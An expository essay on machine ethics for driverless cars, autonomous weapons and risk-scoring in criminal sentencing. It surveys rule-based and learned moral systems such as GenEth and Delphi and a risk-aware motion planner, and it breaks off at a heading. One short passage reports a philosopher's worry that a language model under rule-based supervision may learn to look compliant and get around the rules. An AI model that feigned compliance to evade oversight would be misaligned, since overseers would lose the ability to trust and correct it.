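# Machine ethics in driving, military targeting and criminal sentencing

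## What machine ethics is and where moral choices enter a machine's decision

Machine ethics is the field that tries to make machines take moral considerations into account in their own decisions. It takes these considerations from moral philosophy and the means of programming them from computer science. People in the field call a machine built this way an artificial moral agent, meaning that moral considerations affect what it does. The term does not imply that the machine is conscious or could deserve blame. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the two most common examples are driverless cars and autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Criminal sentencing is a natural third example because courts already use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again.

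The ethics of using AI is a different and larger subject than machine ethics. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, who edited the collection *Machine Ethics* (2011), contrast an ordinary vacuum cleaner, which a person steers, with a Roomba, which cleans a room by itself. When people use a tool, Anderson and Anderson write, the burden of using it ethically always rests with them. Any consideration that ought to affect the Roomba's path, however, has to be in the machine before it starts. Whether a court should buy a risk-scoring program is a question about the ethics of use, while how the program weighs jailing a defendant needlessly against failing to foresee a crime is a question of machine ethics. The distinction is not sharp, because a person also set that weighing, only earlier and outside the courtroom. It therefore helps to ask whose ethics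 a machine reflects, since they are usually somebody's.

Authors also disagree about how much the field covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* gives a broad definition, on which machine ethics ensures that machines behave acceptably towards people, and a narrower one, on which a machine should weigh the values of different groups and explain its reasoning. The broad definition includes ordinary product safety, such as a kettle that switches itself off. The most demanding notions, according to the entry, may not describe anything that exists today. A definition between these extremes suits the three domains best. It would include a car that trades off a pedestrian's safety against a passenger's comfort in its own calculations, even if the car can't explain its reasoning.

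Machine ethics is about twenty years old as an organised field. In 2005 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium where computer scientists and philosophers tried to clarify what the new field was and compared ways of building an ethical machine. *The status of machine ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) summarises the work presented there. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) gives an example of a program that derived an ethical principle from correct judgements and then followed it, at least in a limited domain. The publisher of Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009) advertised it as the first book on the challenge of building artificial moral agents.

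### Four kinds of ethical machine

Most discussions of what such a machine could be start from a classification by the philosopher James Moor. The first category in his *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) is the ethical impact agent, which is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. His example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. A navigation program that sends commuter traffic past a school also counts, even if its designers never thought about children. Calling a watch an "agent" does not imply that it has a mind. According to *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, the moral assessment concerns the device's foreseeable consequences and has nothing to do with mental states.

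An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. Moor mentions the cockpit device that warns pilots when they are near the ground. Automatic emergency braking is the equivalent in cars. It stops the car for an obstacle without any representation of why running people over is bad.

An explicit ethical agent identifies ethical information in a variety of situations, works out what to do, and can find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would consistently follow the rules of war. The governor is an attempt at an explicit agent, though for a narrow range of situations.

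Full ethical agents, such as a human judge passing sentence, also make ethical judgements, but they have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for thoughts that are about something) as well. Moor leaves open whether a machine could ever be a full ethical agent. He thinks researchers need not wait for the answer, since a chess program plays well without consciousness. He recommends aiming for explicit agents because he considers full agents too ambitious a goal for now and implicit agents too modest a one. Other philosophers doubt that anything without feelings could be a moral agent at all.

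For machines already in use, the most important border is the one between implicit and explicit, and it is blurry. Anderson and Anderson report that some place a neural network that has learned ethical behaviour from examples in a grey area between the two. Susan Leigh Anderson's test is whether the machine can justify what it does by citing the principle it used. Many systems on the roads and in the courts would fail that test, even though they do more than a cockpit alarm does. A car's planning software, for example, may assign a number to how bad it is to hit a cyclist without containing any principle that could justify the number. Moor's categories classify whole machines, but a machine in any category can have moral choices in several of its parts, and finding them requires breaking a decision into its steps.

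### Five steps of a decision

A much-cited model of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divides the work a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) interpret recent AI as an improvement in prediction. They separate prediction from "judgment", their term for determining payoffs, or how good or bad each result would be. Combining the two schemes and adding a person's check before the action gives five steps: observe, predict, value the outcomes, choose, human review.

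More than one of these steps involves a moral choice, as a small example with invented numbers shows. In the example, a program recommends whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail.

The program's data cover arrests and convictions, not the crimes themselves, so it counts arrests. Two people who have done the same things can have different records if the police patrol one person's street every night and the other's once a month. Somebody decided that an arrest was a good enough stand-in for a crime, and somebody decided whether to include the defendant's age or an arrest at fifteen.

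The program uses the records to predict the probability, say 20 per cent, of a particular event. That event might be a new arrest for any offence (including driving without a licence), a new arrest for violence, or a missed court date. The choice of event affects who is classed as dangerous, and a perfectly accurate forecast can still be of the wrong event.

Values enter when the machine compares release with jail. Suppose *p* is the probability of a new offence, *H* is the harm that the offence would do, and *D* is the harm that jail does to the defendant, who may lose a job or a home. The risk of release, in the standard sense of probability multiplied by the size of the harm, is *p* × *H*. If jail prevents the offence altogether, the harm from jail is *D*. These two expressions form a simple cost function, a formula that scores each option so that the machine can choose the one with the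 lowest total. The weights *H* and *D* determine how much each harm counts against the other. No amount of data about past defendants will supply these weights, so someone has to choose them. Leaving out a factor, such as the effect on the defendant's children, is also a choice, because it gives that factor a weight of zero.

The program then recommends jail when *p* × *H* is greater than *D*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *D*/*H*. If the designers count the offence as four times as bad as the detention, the threshold is 25 per cent and the defendant goes home. If they count it as ten times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent and the same defendant, with the same record and forecast, goes to jail. The ratio also determines which error the court will tolerate. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 20 per cent chance of offending. With a 10 per cent threshold, all of them stay in jail,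 including about 80 who would not have offended. With a 25 per cent threshold, all of them go home and about 20 offend. Better software could distinguish the 20 from the 80 more accurately, but until it does so perfectly, somebody has to decide how many unnecessary detentions are as bad as one offence.

Designers can leave some considerations out of the sum and treat them as hard constraints, which rule an option out whatever its benefits. They might forbid jail before trial on any charge that could not lead to prison on conviction. The program would then rule out jail before it compares the options, even with a forecast of 90 per cent. Whether to treat a consideration as a weight or a constraint is itself a moral choice, and philosophers have long debated it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) argues that when machines learn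 from numerical rewards, designers who attach those rewards to outcomes drift towards consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong. Designers have no widely accepted ethical theory to install instead, so the format in which a machine stores its goals can commit it to one side of an unresolved philosophical dispute.

Finally, a judge reviews the recommendation. This step is meant to bring human judgement back in, but its design can discourage that. Someone has decided whether the judge sees "20 per cent" or the word "moderate", and whether she has two minutes for the case or twenty. If she must write out her reasons only when she departs from the program's recommendation, agreeing with it is easier.

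An error at the first step can make the later ones useless. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car killed a pedestrian. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of the problem was that the system classified her first as unknown, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and decided to brake only moments before the crash. Any weight the designers had given to pedestrians' lives could not protect her, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

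### How much of the decision to hand over

Delegation is how much of a decision people hand over to a machine, and three degrees are enough for most purposes. A machine can advise, as decision-support systems do when they recommend or rank options and leave the formal decision to a person. It can also act under the supervision of someone able to stop it, or act alone. Military writers make a similar distinction between a human "in the loop", whose approval the machine needs before it acts, and a human "on the loop", who can intervene but whose approval isn't required.

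The degree of automation can differ from step to step. A targeting system might observe and predict without human help while an officer values the outcomes and chooses. Parasuraman and colleagues propose using their model to decide which functions to automate and how far. They warn that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and can place new demands on the operator. For example, an officer who used to look for targets now has to check the system's list of them.

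A machine's competence at making a decision does not settle whether it should make it. Moor points out that a robot might be perfectly competent to choose a person's next meal, yet she might justifiably prefer to choose for herself. But he also notes that the human relief effort after Hurricane Katrina was so badly coordinated that a competent machine might have been quicker and fairer in deciding whom to help first. Susan Leigh Anderson is more cautious. As Anderson and Anderson summarise her position, it would be prudent to build ethical advisers before autonomous agents, and machines should not act autonomously in domains where correct behaviour is controversial. Some of her colleagues are uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions at all.

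Read strictly, her advice would keep machines from acting alone in all three domains, since people disagree about whom a car should protect, whom an army may kill and what a criminal deserves. That seems too strong for cars. Hardly anyone disputes that a car should stop for a child in the road, and most driving is like that. The advice makes more sense applied to parts of a domain, and the three domains differ a good deal in how large the disputed part is. They differ in other ways too:

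| | Driverless cars | Military targeting | Criminal sentencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Fractions of a second to a few seconds in an emergency | Seconds against an incoming missile; hours or days for a planned strike | Days to months |
| Is the harm intended? | No, it is a side effect of travel | Yes for the target; a side effect for civilians nearby | Yes, punishment is meant to be a burden |
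| Who bears it | Passengers and other road users | Enemy fighters, and civilians close to them | The defendant and their family; future victims if a released offender commits another crime |
| Which law applies | Traffic law, vehicle safety rules, product liability | The law of war | Criminal law and procedure, constitutional and human rights |
| Delegation today | Acts alone in some driverless taxi services; in most other cars it assists a driver | Mixed: some defensive weapons fire under supervision; much targeting software advises | Mostly advises a judge |

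The law of war includes two rules that a programmer might try to write into a machine. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at military targets, so it resembles a hard constraint in the terms used above. Proportionality forbids an attack where the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Applying it requires weighing the two, and the law doesn't specify, for example, how many civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying a radar.

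The time available explains part of the bottom row. A car with one second to act cannot wait for a reviewer, so its designers have to make every moral choice beforehand, for situations they can only imagine. The fifth step either disappears or happens later, when engineers study crashes. A court has weeks, so if it lets a program decide, it does so to save money or to make sentences more consistent, and it has to defend the choice on those grounds.

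Intention matters more to the objections that people raise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ethicists generally treat deaths from driverless cars as a deeply regrettable but foreseeable side effect, whereas some consider killing by an autonomous weapon always unacceptable. A lower death toll is therefore a strong argument for driverless cars, but it doesn't answer these critics' objection to autonomous weapons. Sentencing is closer to military targeting in this respect than it may appear, because a court that sends someone to prison harms that person on purpose. The court claims to do so because of what the person did, which is different from predicting what they will do next.

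## How moral requirements are built into a machine

Before a machine can follow a moral requirement, someone has to put it into a form the machine can compute with. Top-down designs give the machine moral rules or principles, bottom-up designs have it learn from examples of human judgement, and hybrid designs combine the two. Wallach and Allen drew this division in *Moral Machines*, and it has lasted. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on getting AI to act in line with human values and found Wallach and Allen's ideas throughout.

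### Rules written in advance

The simplest top-down machine has a list of prohibitions written in logic, such as "if an action harms a person, it is forbidden." The machine receives a description of an action and rules the action out if the description satisfies the "if" part. This rule would stop a surgeon from cutting into a willing patient. The programmer can add exceptions for surgery, vaccinations, and a firefighter who breaks someone's rib while dragging them out of a house, but has to think of each one beforehand. Olson (2026) also objects in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* that such rules cover only the action and not its purpose. They cannot distinguish a firm that cuts pollution out of duty from one that does it for publicity.

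Top-down designs can also calculate which action is right. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes Jeremy, a program that implements Jeremy Bentham's theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the most pleasure after displeasure is subtracted. For each person affected, the user enters how pleasant the result would be, from 2 down to −2, and how likely it is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total. A very pleasant result that is somewhat likely counts for 2 × 0.5 = 1. A machine may well do these sums more impartially than a person would. But under this theory, it can be right to kill one person to save five, and most ethicists think that is wrong.

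Olson's alternative is to give the machine a test for rules instead of the rules themselves. The test comes from the 18th-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that you should act only on a maxim that you could will everyone to act on. A maxim has the form "I will do this action for this purpose." The test is whether you could will everyone to act on it without contradiction, not whether you would like them to. Philosophers disagree about what sort of contradiction Kant meant. Olson adopts the practical interpretation, defended by Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard, on which a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose in a world where everyone acted on the maxim.

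Olson's main example is Karli, who wants money to travel and considers promising Jan to repay a loan that she has no intention of repaying. The program's first input is her maxim:

*For*(*Does*(Karli, false promise to Jan), *HasTravelMoney*(Karli))

It also needs some facts about the world: at least one other person wants travel money, a promise to repay gets someone money only if the lender believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

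The program then turns the maxim into a universal law by replacing the names with variables. Everyone who shares Karli's purpose now does the same kind of thing to somebody:

For every agent *a*: *Wills*(*a*, *HasTravelMoney*(*a*)) → there is an agent *b* such that *Does*(*a*, false promise to *b*)

The contradiction test takes three steps.

1. Karli wills the universal law. Somebody else wants travel money, so in that world somebody makes a false promise, nobody believes promises to repay, and such promises no longer bring in money. In Olson's logic anyone who wills something also wills whatever follows from it. Karli therefore wills that her promise does not get her the money.
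2. Karli also wills her own maxim. To do something for a purpose, a rational agent must take the action to be a cause of that purpose, so she wills that her promise does get her the money.
3. The logic does not allow an agent to will something and its opposite. The maxim is impermissible.

Olson proves two more results this way. One is a prohibition on murdering a rival candidate to get a job and hold it securely. If everyone did this, somebody who wanted the job would murder Karli too, so she would not hold it securely. The other is a looser duty to help somebody at some time, which comes from testing a policy of never helping anyone in order to have more leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so if everyone followed this policy, nobody would help anybody. Since people cannot survive without some help, Karli would be dead and unable to will anything. The surgeon passes the test without a special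 exception, because cutting willing patients to save their lives would still work if every surgeon did it.

These are formal proofs of textbook cases, and they depend heavily on the assumptions Olson supplies. Taken literally, the third fact about promising implies that a single false promise anywhere destroys everyone's trust, but in practice promising survives many liars. Olson acknowledges this and plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most", though the contradiction would then depend on how many liars promising can survive, which is an empirical question. Clearing a maxim is also computationally difficult. A program can condemn a maxim by finding one contradiction, but to clear one it must prove that none exists, which no general procedure can do for every case in a logic this expressive.

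The description of the action causes even more trouble. If the input accurately describes the murder as "destroying a collection of cells", the maxim may pass. Olson concedes that choosing the right description probably takes moral judgement, so the formula may reduce the machine's need for human judgement without removing it. A weapon would have the same problem choosing between "fire at an armed man" and "fire at a farmer carrying a rifle" as the maxim to test.

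### Principles and verdicts learned from cases

Anderson and Anderson start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that we have several duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case. Anderson and colleagues wanted a procedure, so they took cases on which ethicists agree and had a program look for a principle that would yield the same verdicts.

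The medical program MedEthEx advises whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores how far each option satisfies or violates three duties (avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy) on a scale from −2 to +2. In one training case, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and the correct answer is to accept the refusal. The dilemma has 18 possible cases, and four were enough for the program to find a principle that covered the rest.

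Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, apply the method to deciding whether a car's automated control should take over from a human driver. They use five duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. Suppose the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores +1 for staying in lane and −1 for autonomy, while leaving the driver alone scores −1 and +1. Ethicists prefer taking control. The program subtracts the scores for leaving the driver alone from those for taking control, and records that the preferred action scores 2 higher on staying in lane and 2 lower on autonomy.

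The program begins with a principle so permissive that it endorses every preference, including the wrong ones. It then raises the minimum score on each duty until the wrong preferences drop out. If a right one drops out too, it adds an alternative clause to bring that one back. After four cases it arrives at the principle that one action is preferable to another if any of these holds:

- it scores at least 1 point better on staying in lane;
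- it scores at least 1 point better on preventing collisions;
- it loses no more than 1 point on staying in lane, no more than 1 on autonomy and no more than 3 on preventing harm.

This principle gives the right verdict in all four cases, and anyone can read it and trace each clause to the cases behind it. But it fails in another case from the same paper, in which a person is in front of the car and the driver can't change lanes and has not begun to brake. Leaving the driver in control gains 2 points on autonomy and loses 2 on preventing harm. The third clause allows a loss of up to 3, so the principle leaves the driver in control and the car heading for the pedestrian. The ethicists' verdict is to take over. The method is meant to revise the principle once the program has this case, but until then nothing warns the user that the principle is wrong.

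The scores are also open to dispute. The harm at stake gets a 1 for this pedestrian and a 2 for a lone driver about to hit a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind. In a wider test, ethicists agreed with GenEth's judgement on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88 per cent. That rate is respectable for an adviser, but for a car it would matter a good deal which 17 questions it got wrong.

Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, learns from the moral judgements of a crowd instead of ethicists. For *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) assembled 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Each example pairs a short description, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", with a verdict, such as "it's bad". Training adjusts the 11 billion parameters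 of a language model until its output tends to match the crowd's verdicts. The researchers do not supply duties or scores, and the training does not produce a principle. The model's verdicts still vary with context. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' on 92.8 per cent of examples it had not seen before. Among OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent and GPT-4 79.5 per cent. The comparison favours Delphi because it had trained on judgements from the same collection, and GPT-3 reached 82.8 per cent once the researchers put some examples in its prompt. Delphi also reached 86.9 per cent when trained on only a thousandth of its examples, which suggests that most everyday cases are easy. If so, a high average is weak evidence of good performance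 on rare and difficult cases.

Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that soon after Delphi went online in October 2021, visitors easily obtained racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. According to Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, the developers reported that Delphi struggled to judge unlawful acts, such as whether being in a hurry excuses running a red light.

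In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues measured some of the bias. They combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted an error whenever Delphi disagreed with one. Delphi failed on 1.3 per cent of the statements overall, but on about 6 per cent of those about economic groups, such as poor or homeless people. It also classified eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

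Some of the training data isn't about morality. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point to Delphi's verdict that it is "bad" to drink soy milk if you're allergic to soy. This is health advice, and a system that puts it in the same category as theft has not learned what makes an issue moral.

### Combining reasons with learning

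Jiang and colleagues tried two top-down corrections to Delphi. They retrained it on about 78,000 questions that visitors had typed into the public version, many of them about race and gender, after people had corrected its answers. This cut the error rate on the human rights test from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. They also built a hybrid version that splits a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on each part and on several paraphrases, and adds verdicts from ten general rules, such as "do not kill", taken from the philosopher Bernard Gert. These verdicts often conflict. For "mass genocide for greater good", the verdict on achieving a greater good is positive, but the verdict from the rule against killing is negative. A solver looks for the set of verdicts with the fewest logical conflicts and bases the final answer on that set. In this example, the final answer is negative. The hybrid's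 accuracy was 3.7 per cent higher on deliberately provocative questions and 2.0 per cent lower on ordinary ones.

Unlike Delphi, which only classifies descriptions, the simulated robot in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* also has to act. It delivers packages across a narrow bridge, where it can knock people into the river. People also sometimes fall in by themselves and will drown unless the robot rescues them. It learns to make deliveries by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and coming to favour those that earn the most numerical reward. A separate module handles the moral requirements.

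This module works with default rules, which hold unless a stronger reason overrides them. Under one rule, if a person is in the water, the robot ought to rescue them. Under another, if a person is on the bridge, the robot ought not to push them off. A ranking determines which rule takes priority when the robot cannot obey both. Once the module has worked out what the robot ought to do, it enforces prohibitions and positive duties differently. It enforces the ban on pushing through shielding, which removes from the robot's options any action that would violate the ban. Removing options can't make the robot carry out a rescue, so that duty requires a network trained specifically to reach people in the water.

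The robot learns these rules through correction. At first it may drive past a drowning person. A "moral judge", a group with the authority to correct the robot, then tells it that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the module adds the rule. The robot can learn the ranking in the same way. Its reasoning therefore has a top-down form, with content learned from the bottom up. Unlike Delphi, this method produces rules that people can inspect. In simulation, the robot learned its duties and acted on them.

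But another rule-based program played the judge, so these experiments can't show what would happen with human judges who disagree or make mistakes. The robot will learn whatever ranking the judge gives it. If the judge ranks rescue above not pushing, the robot will push one person off the bridge to reach another who is drowning. The thesis calls this arguably sound reasoning, but many ethicists would call it wrong. The ranking also compares kinds of reason and ignores probabilities, so the same rule covers a slight chance of bumping into someone and a near certainty of it. The thesis discusses this problem.

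### Why a heavy weight is not a constraint

Shielding turns the ban on pushing people into a hard constraint. A designer could instead attach a very large penalty to pushing people and let the robot minimise its total penalty. Even a very large penalty is not equivalent to a hard constraint, as some invented numbers show.

Suppose crossing the bridge while somebody is standing on it carries a 1 per cent chance of knocking them into the river. The cost function assigns 1,000 to a person ending up in the river, whether the robot knocks them in or leaves them there, and 1 to each minute of delay. The constraint forbids any action with more than a 0.1 per cent chance of knocking somebody in.

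| Situation | Cost of crossing now | Cost of waiting | Lowest cost selects | Hard constraint selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person will leave in 5 minutes | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 | 5 | Wait | Wait |
| The person will leave in 30 minutes | 10 | 30 | Cross | Wait |
| Somebody is drowning on the far side, and only the robot can reach them | 10 | 1,000 | Cross | Wait |

In the second situation, the robot with the cost function endangers somebody to save half an hour. The designer can prevent this by raising the cost of a person in the river to 10,000, so that crossing costs 100 and waiting still costs 30. But a two-hour wait costs 120, so the robot would then cross. For any finite cost the designer picks, a long enough delay will make the robot cross.

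The constraint is never overridden like that, which is a weakness in the third situation, where the robot lets one person drown to spare another a 1 per cent risk. The designer could add an exception for rescues, but would then have to specify how much risk a rescue justifies, which again requires weighing. The figure of 0.1 per cent is also a moral choice. Setting it at zero might stop the robot from moving near people at all.

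Anderson and colleagues rejected simple weights for a related reason. They thought a weighted sum couldn't capture how duties bear on one another. The clauses in GenEth are a compromise between weights and constraints. Each clause sets a minimum for every duty, as a constraint does, but an action that fails one clause can still be allowed by another. Designers of driverless cars also have to choose between weights and constraints when they write formulas for risk.

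### What language models change

General-purpose language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, acquire moral knowledge differently. They learn from vast amounts of text, in which material about lying or cruelty is mixed with everything else. Nobody enters a list of duties, and none can be read from the trained model, because what it has learned is spread over billions of parameters. GenEth can display the clause that settled a case. A language model will also give reasons when asked, often good ones, but it may compose them after the fact, and they need not match the process that led to the answer.

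In Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, the philosopher Matthew Brophy argues that the traditional tests for artificial moral agents fit such systems badly. To demand full transparency of them is a category error, he thinks, because it carries over an expectation from human psychology to something without a human mind. He sets aside whether a language model understands morality and asks whether its behaviour reliably approximates what a good human agent would do. He proposes ten criteria:

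- moral concordance: its behaviour fits widely accepted moral principles and norms;
- context sensitivity: it responds to the morally relevant details of a situation;
- normative integrity: it keeps to a coherent set of values and resists biases in its training data;
- metaethical awareness: it respects the fact that people hold different moral views;
- resilience: it withstands attempts to lead it astray;
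- trustworthiness, which draws several of the other criteria together;
- corrigibility: people can correct it;
- partial transparency: it gives a usable justification, even if not a full account of its workings;
- functional autonomy: it can operate independently within ethical limits;
- moral imagination: it can go beyond the moral ideas in its training data.

Brophy illustrates the criteria with an imaginary driverless bus and adds demonstrations in which ChatGPT-4o reasons through the bus's dilemmas. He admits that several of the criteria are hard to measure. They can also conflict. He does not want rigid consistency, since some variation in a model's answers may reflect a finer grasp of the circumstances. But the variation may equally be noise, and an evaluator needs a way to tell which it is.

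If the facts of a case stay the same and only the words change, sensitivity to context can't explain a different verdict. The human rights experiment on Delphi includes a large test of roughly this kind. When Jiang and colleagues inserted the word "should", so that a statement read "poor people should have the right to own property", the error rate fell from 1.3 to 0.2 per cent, or from about 105 statements to about 16. They suggest that the original wording reads as a description of the world as it is, and the new wording as a description of the world as it ought to be. That is a fair interpretation, and it means the two versions differ somewhat in meaning. Still, for anyone who relied on the answers, adding one word would have changed whether the system affirmed somebody's rights in around 90 cases.

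The opposite test changes the facts and checks whether the verdict changes as it should. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations with added details. Delphi's verdicts moved in the same direction as people's every time, and by a similar amount in 74.5 per cent of cases. Its verdicts responded well to relevant differences but were also sensitive to phrasing, so success on one test does not guarantee success on the other.

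Delphi is a specialised model, so the results may not carry over to general ones. But GPT-3's improvement from 60.2 to 82.8 per cent shows that the prompt can greatly affect a general model's moral verdicts, although that experiment added examples instead of rewording the question. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are also several generations old. Testing a model on many wordings of each scenario gives better evidence about its stability than a demonstration like Brophy's, in which a model handles a few scenarios well. Stability would matter especially for a model that advised a judge, because prosecution and defence describe the same events in different words.

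Brophy doubts that having a rule-based system supervise a language model would stabilise it. He argues that the model may learn to look compliant, and that a very capable one could get around the rules. The hybrid version of Delphi made modest gains from added rules, but it is a poor test of his worry because the rules worked on Delphi's finished verdicts and gave the model no incentive to get around them.

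### Getting "ought" from "is"

Many philosophers hold that facts about what people approve of cannot establish what is right. Talat and colleagues raise a version of this objection to Delphi. Jiang and colleagues present the system as descriptive, meaning that it predicts how American participants would judge, and they do not endorse its verdicts. Talat and colleagues reply that the output "it's wrong" is a prescription, whatever the system's makers call it. A machine that acts on such outputs treats the average view as the correct one.

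They compare this with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. Averaging worked there because the ox had an actual weight, whereas moral questions have no similar answer to check against, and the majority can be badly wrong. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views of Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could reproduce the prejudice. Majorities also accepted slavery until argument and dissent changed their minds. Olson concludes that machine ethics can't be purely bottom-up.

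Jiang and colleagues answer that principles also have to come from somewhere. Researchers who build a top-down system must use their own values even to decide which principles to consider. A large collection of other people's judgements reduces that influence but, they admit, does not eliminate it. Olson's own procedure partly supports them. He prefers the practical interpretation of Kant partly because it handles difficult cases such as violence, and he describes murdering a rival candidate as clearly impermissible before he proves it. If the formula had permitted the murder, the natural response would have been to reject the formula, so his method already relies partly on intuitions about cases.

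This reply shows that top-down designers also rely on human judgement, at an earlier stage, but it doesn't make the inference from "is" to "ought" valid. John Rawls, whom both the Andersons and Jiang and colleagues cite, thought ethics should proceed by adjusting principles to fit our firmest judgements about cases, and giving up some of those judgements when they conflict with a good principle. Delphi on its own does only half of this, since it has no principle for correcting the crowd's judgements.

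The remaining part of the objection, which seems the stronger one, concerns the right to argue back. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi's verdicts belong to no one, so nobody has to defend them. GenEth also learned from cases, but a critic can find the clause that would leave a careless driver in control and ask the ethicists to change it. Learning from judgements is therefore less of a problem when people can inspect and dispute what the machine has learned. In driving, war and punishment, laws and treaties already set many of the requirements, and people can contest those in public. The law still leaves a great deal open, such as how much room a car should give a cyclist when moving over takes it closer to a lorry.

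## How a driverless car distributes risk

Suppose a driverless car is driving between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving towards the lorry makes the cyclist safer and the car's passenger less safe, because the passenger would come off worse in a collision with something that heavy. Moving towards the cyclist does the reverse. Every position in the lane leaves both people at some risk, so the car has to divide the risk between them. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, uses this example to explain why planning a path is a moral matter even when nothing goes wrong. The IEAI, an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, makes the same point about when a car brakes and how much distance it keeps.

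Human drivers also divide risk, mostly by habits that vary from driver to driver. A fleet of cars with the same software would repeat one division millions of times. In Geisslinger's simulations, cars with different moral settings took paths that were hard to tell apart in any one scene, but the injuries added up differently. A car could therefore treat cyclists worse than passengers without ever doing anything that looks wrong. Manufacturers have a reason to build such cars because passengers are their customers.

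Much of the public debate has been about emergencies in which a car must choose whom to kill. These are versions of the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. A planner that calculates risk doesn't need a separate rule for these emergencies. It can use the same formula as when it overtakes a cyclist, although the risks are larger.

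### How the planner estimates risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that divides risk by an explicit formula. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023. The planner repeats four steps ten times a second:

1. It generates many possible paths for the next two seconds and estimates the risk that each path creates for each person.
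2. It sorts the paths into classes of validity, partly by whether they exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
3. It scores the paths in the best available class with a cost function.
4. The car follows the path with the lowest cost until the next round of planning.

Risk is again probability multiplied by harm. A neural network uses a map of the road and the recent movements of everyone nearby to predict where each of them will be at each tenth of a second. Each prediction is a most likely position with a bell-shaped spread of other positions around it. The planner gets the probability of a collision by calculating how much of that spread overlaps with the space the car would occupy.

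Harm depends mainly on how abruptly a collision changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with road user B, with masses *m*A and *m*B, the change is

Δ*v*A = *m*B / (*m*A + *m*B) × (speed of A relative to B)

Take a car of 1,500 kg at 50 km/h that hits a cyclist from behind, where the cyclist and bicycle weigh 90 kg and are moving at 15 km/h. The relative speed is 35 km/h. The cyclist's speed changes by 33 km/h and the car's by 2 km/h. The planner converts this change into a number between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve:

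*H* = 1 / (1 + e^(*c*₀ − *c*₁Δ*v* − *c*area))

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients from American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for people with no protection. The term *c*area adjusts for which part of a vehicle is hit. The result is the probability that such a crash causes an injury rated serious or worse on a standard medical scale.

This scoring method settles moral questions as well as engineering ones. The researchers deliberately do not rank death against lifelong disability, so a crash that would almost certainly kill and one that would almost certainly cause a serious but survivable injury both score close to 1. Age, gender and property damage do not affect the score. The crash records made a collision on the driver's side look worse than one on the other side, because the driver's seat is always occupied and the seat beside it is often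 empty. A planner that copied this pattern would have given a front-seat passenger less weight than a driver, so the researchers made the two sides equal.

For each person, the planner keeps only the highest risk reached at any moment along the path. Adding up the risks from every moment would count the same possible collision more than once, because a car that is about to hit someone now is likely to still be about to hit them a tenth of a second later. With only the highest risk counted, a brief danger can get the same score as one that lasts the whole two seconds.

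The probabilities cover only uncertainty about where other people will go. They leave out the chance that the car has missed or misidentified somebody, as happened in the Uber crash.

### A ceiling that can give way

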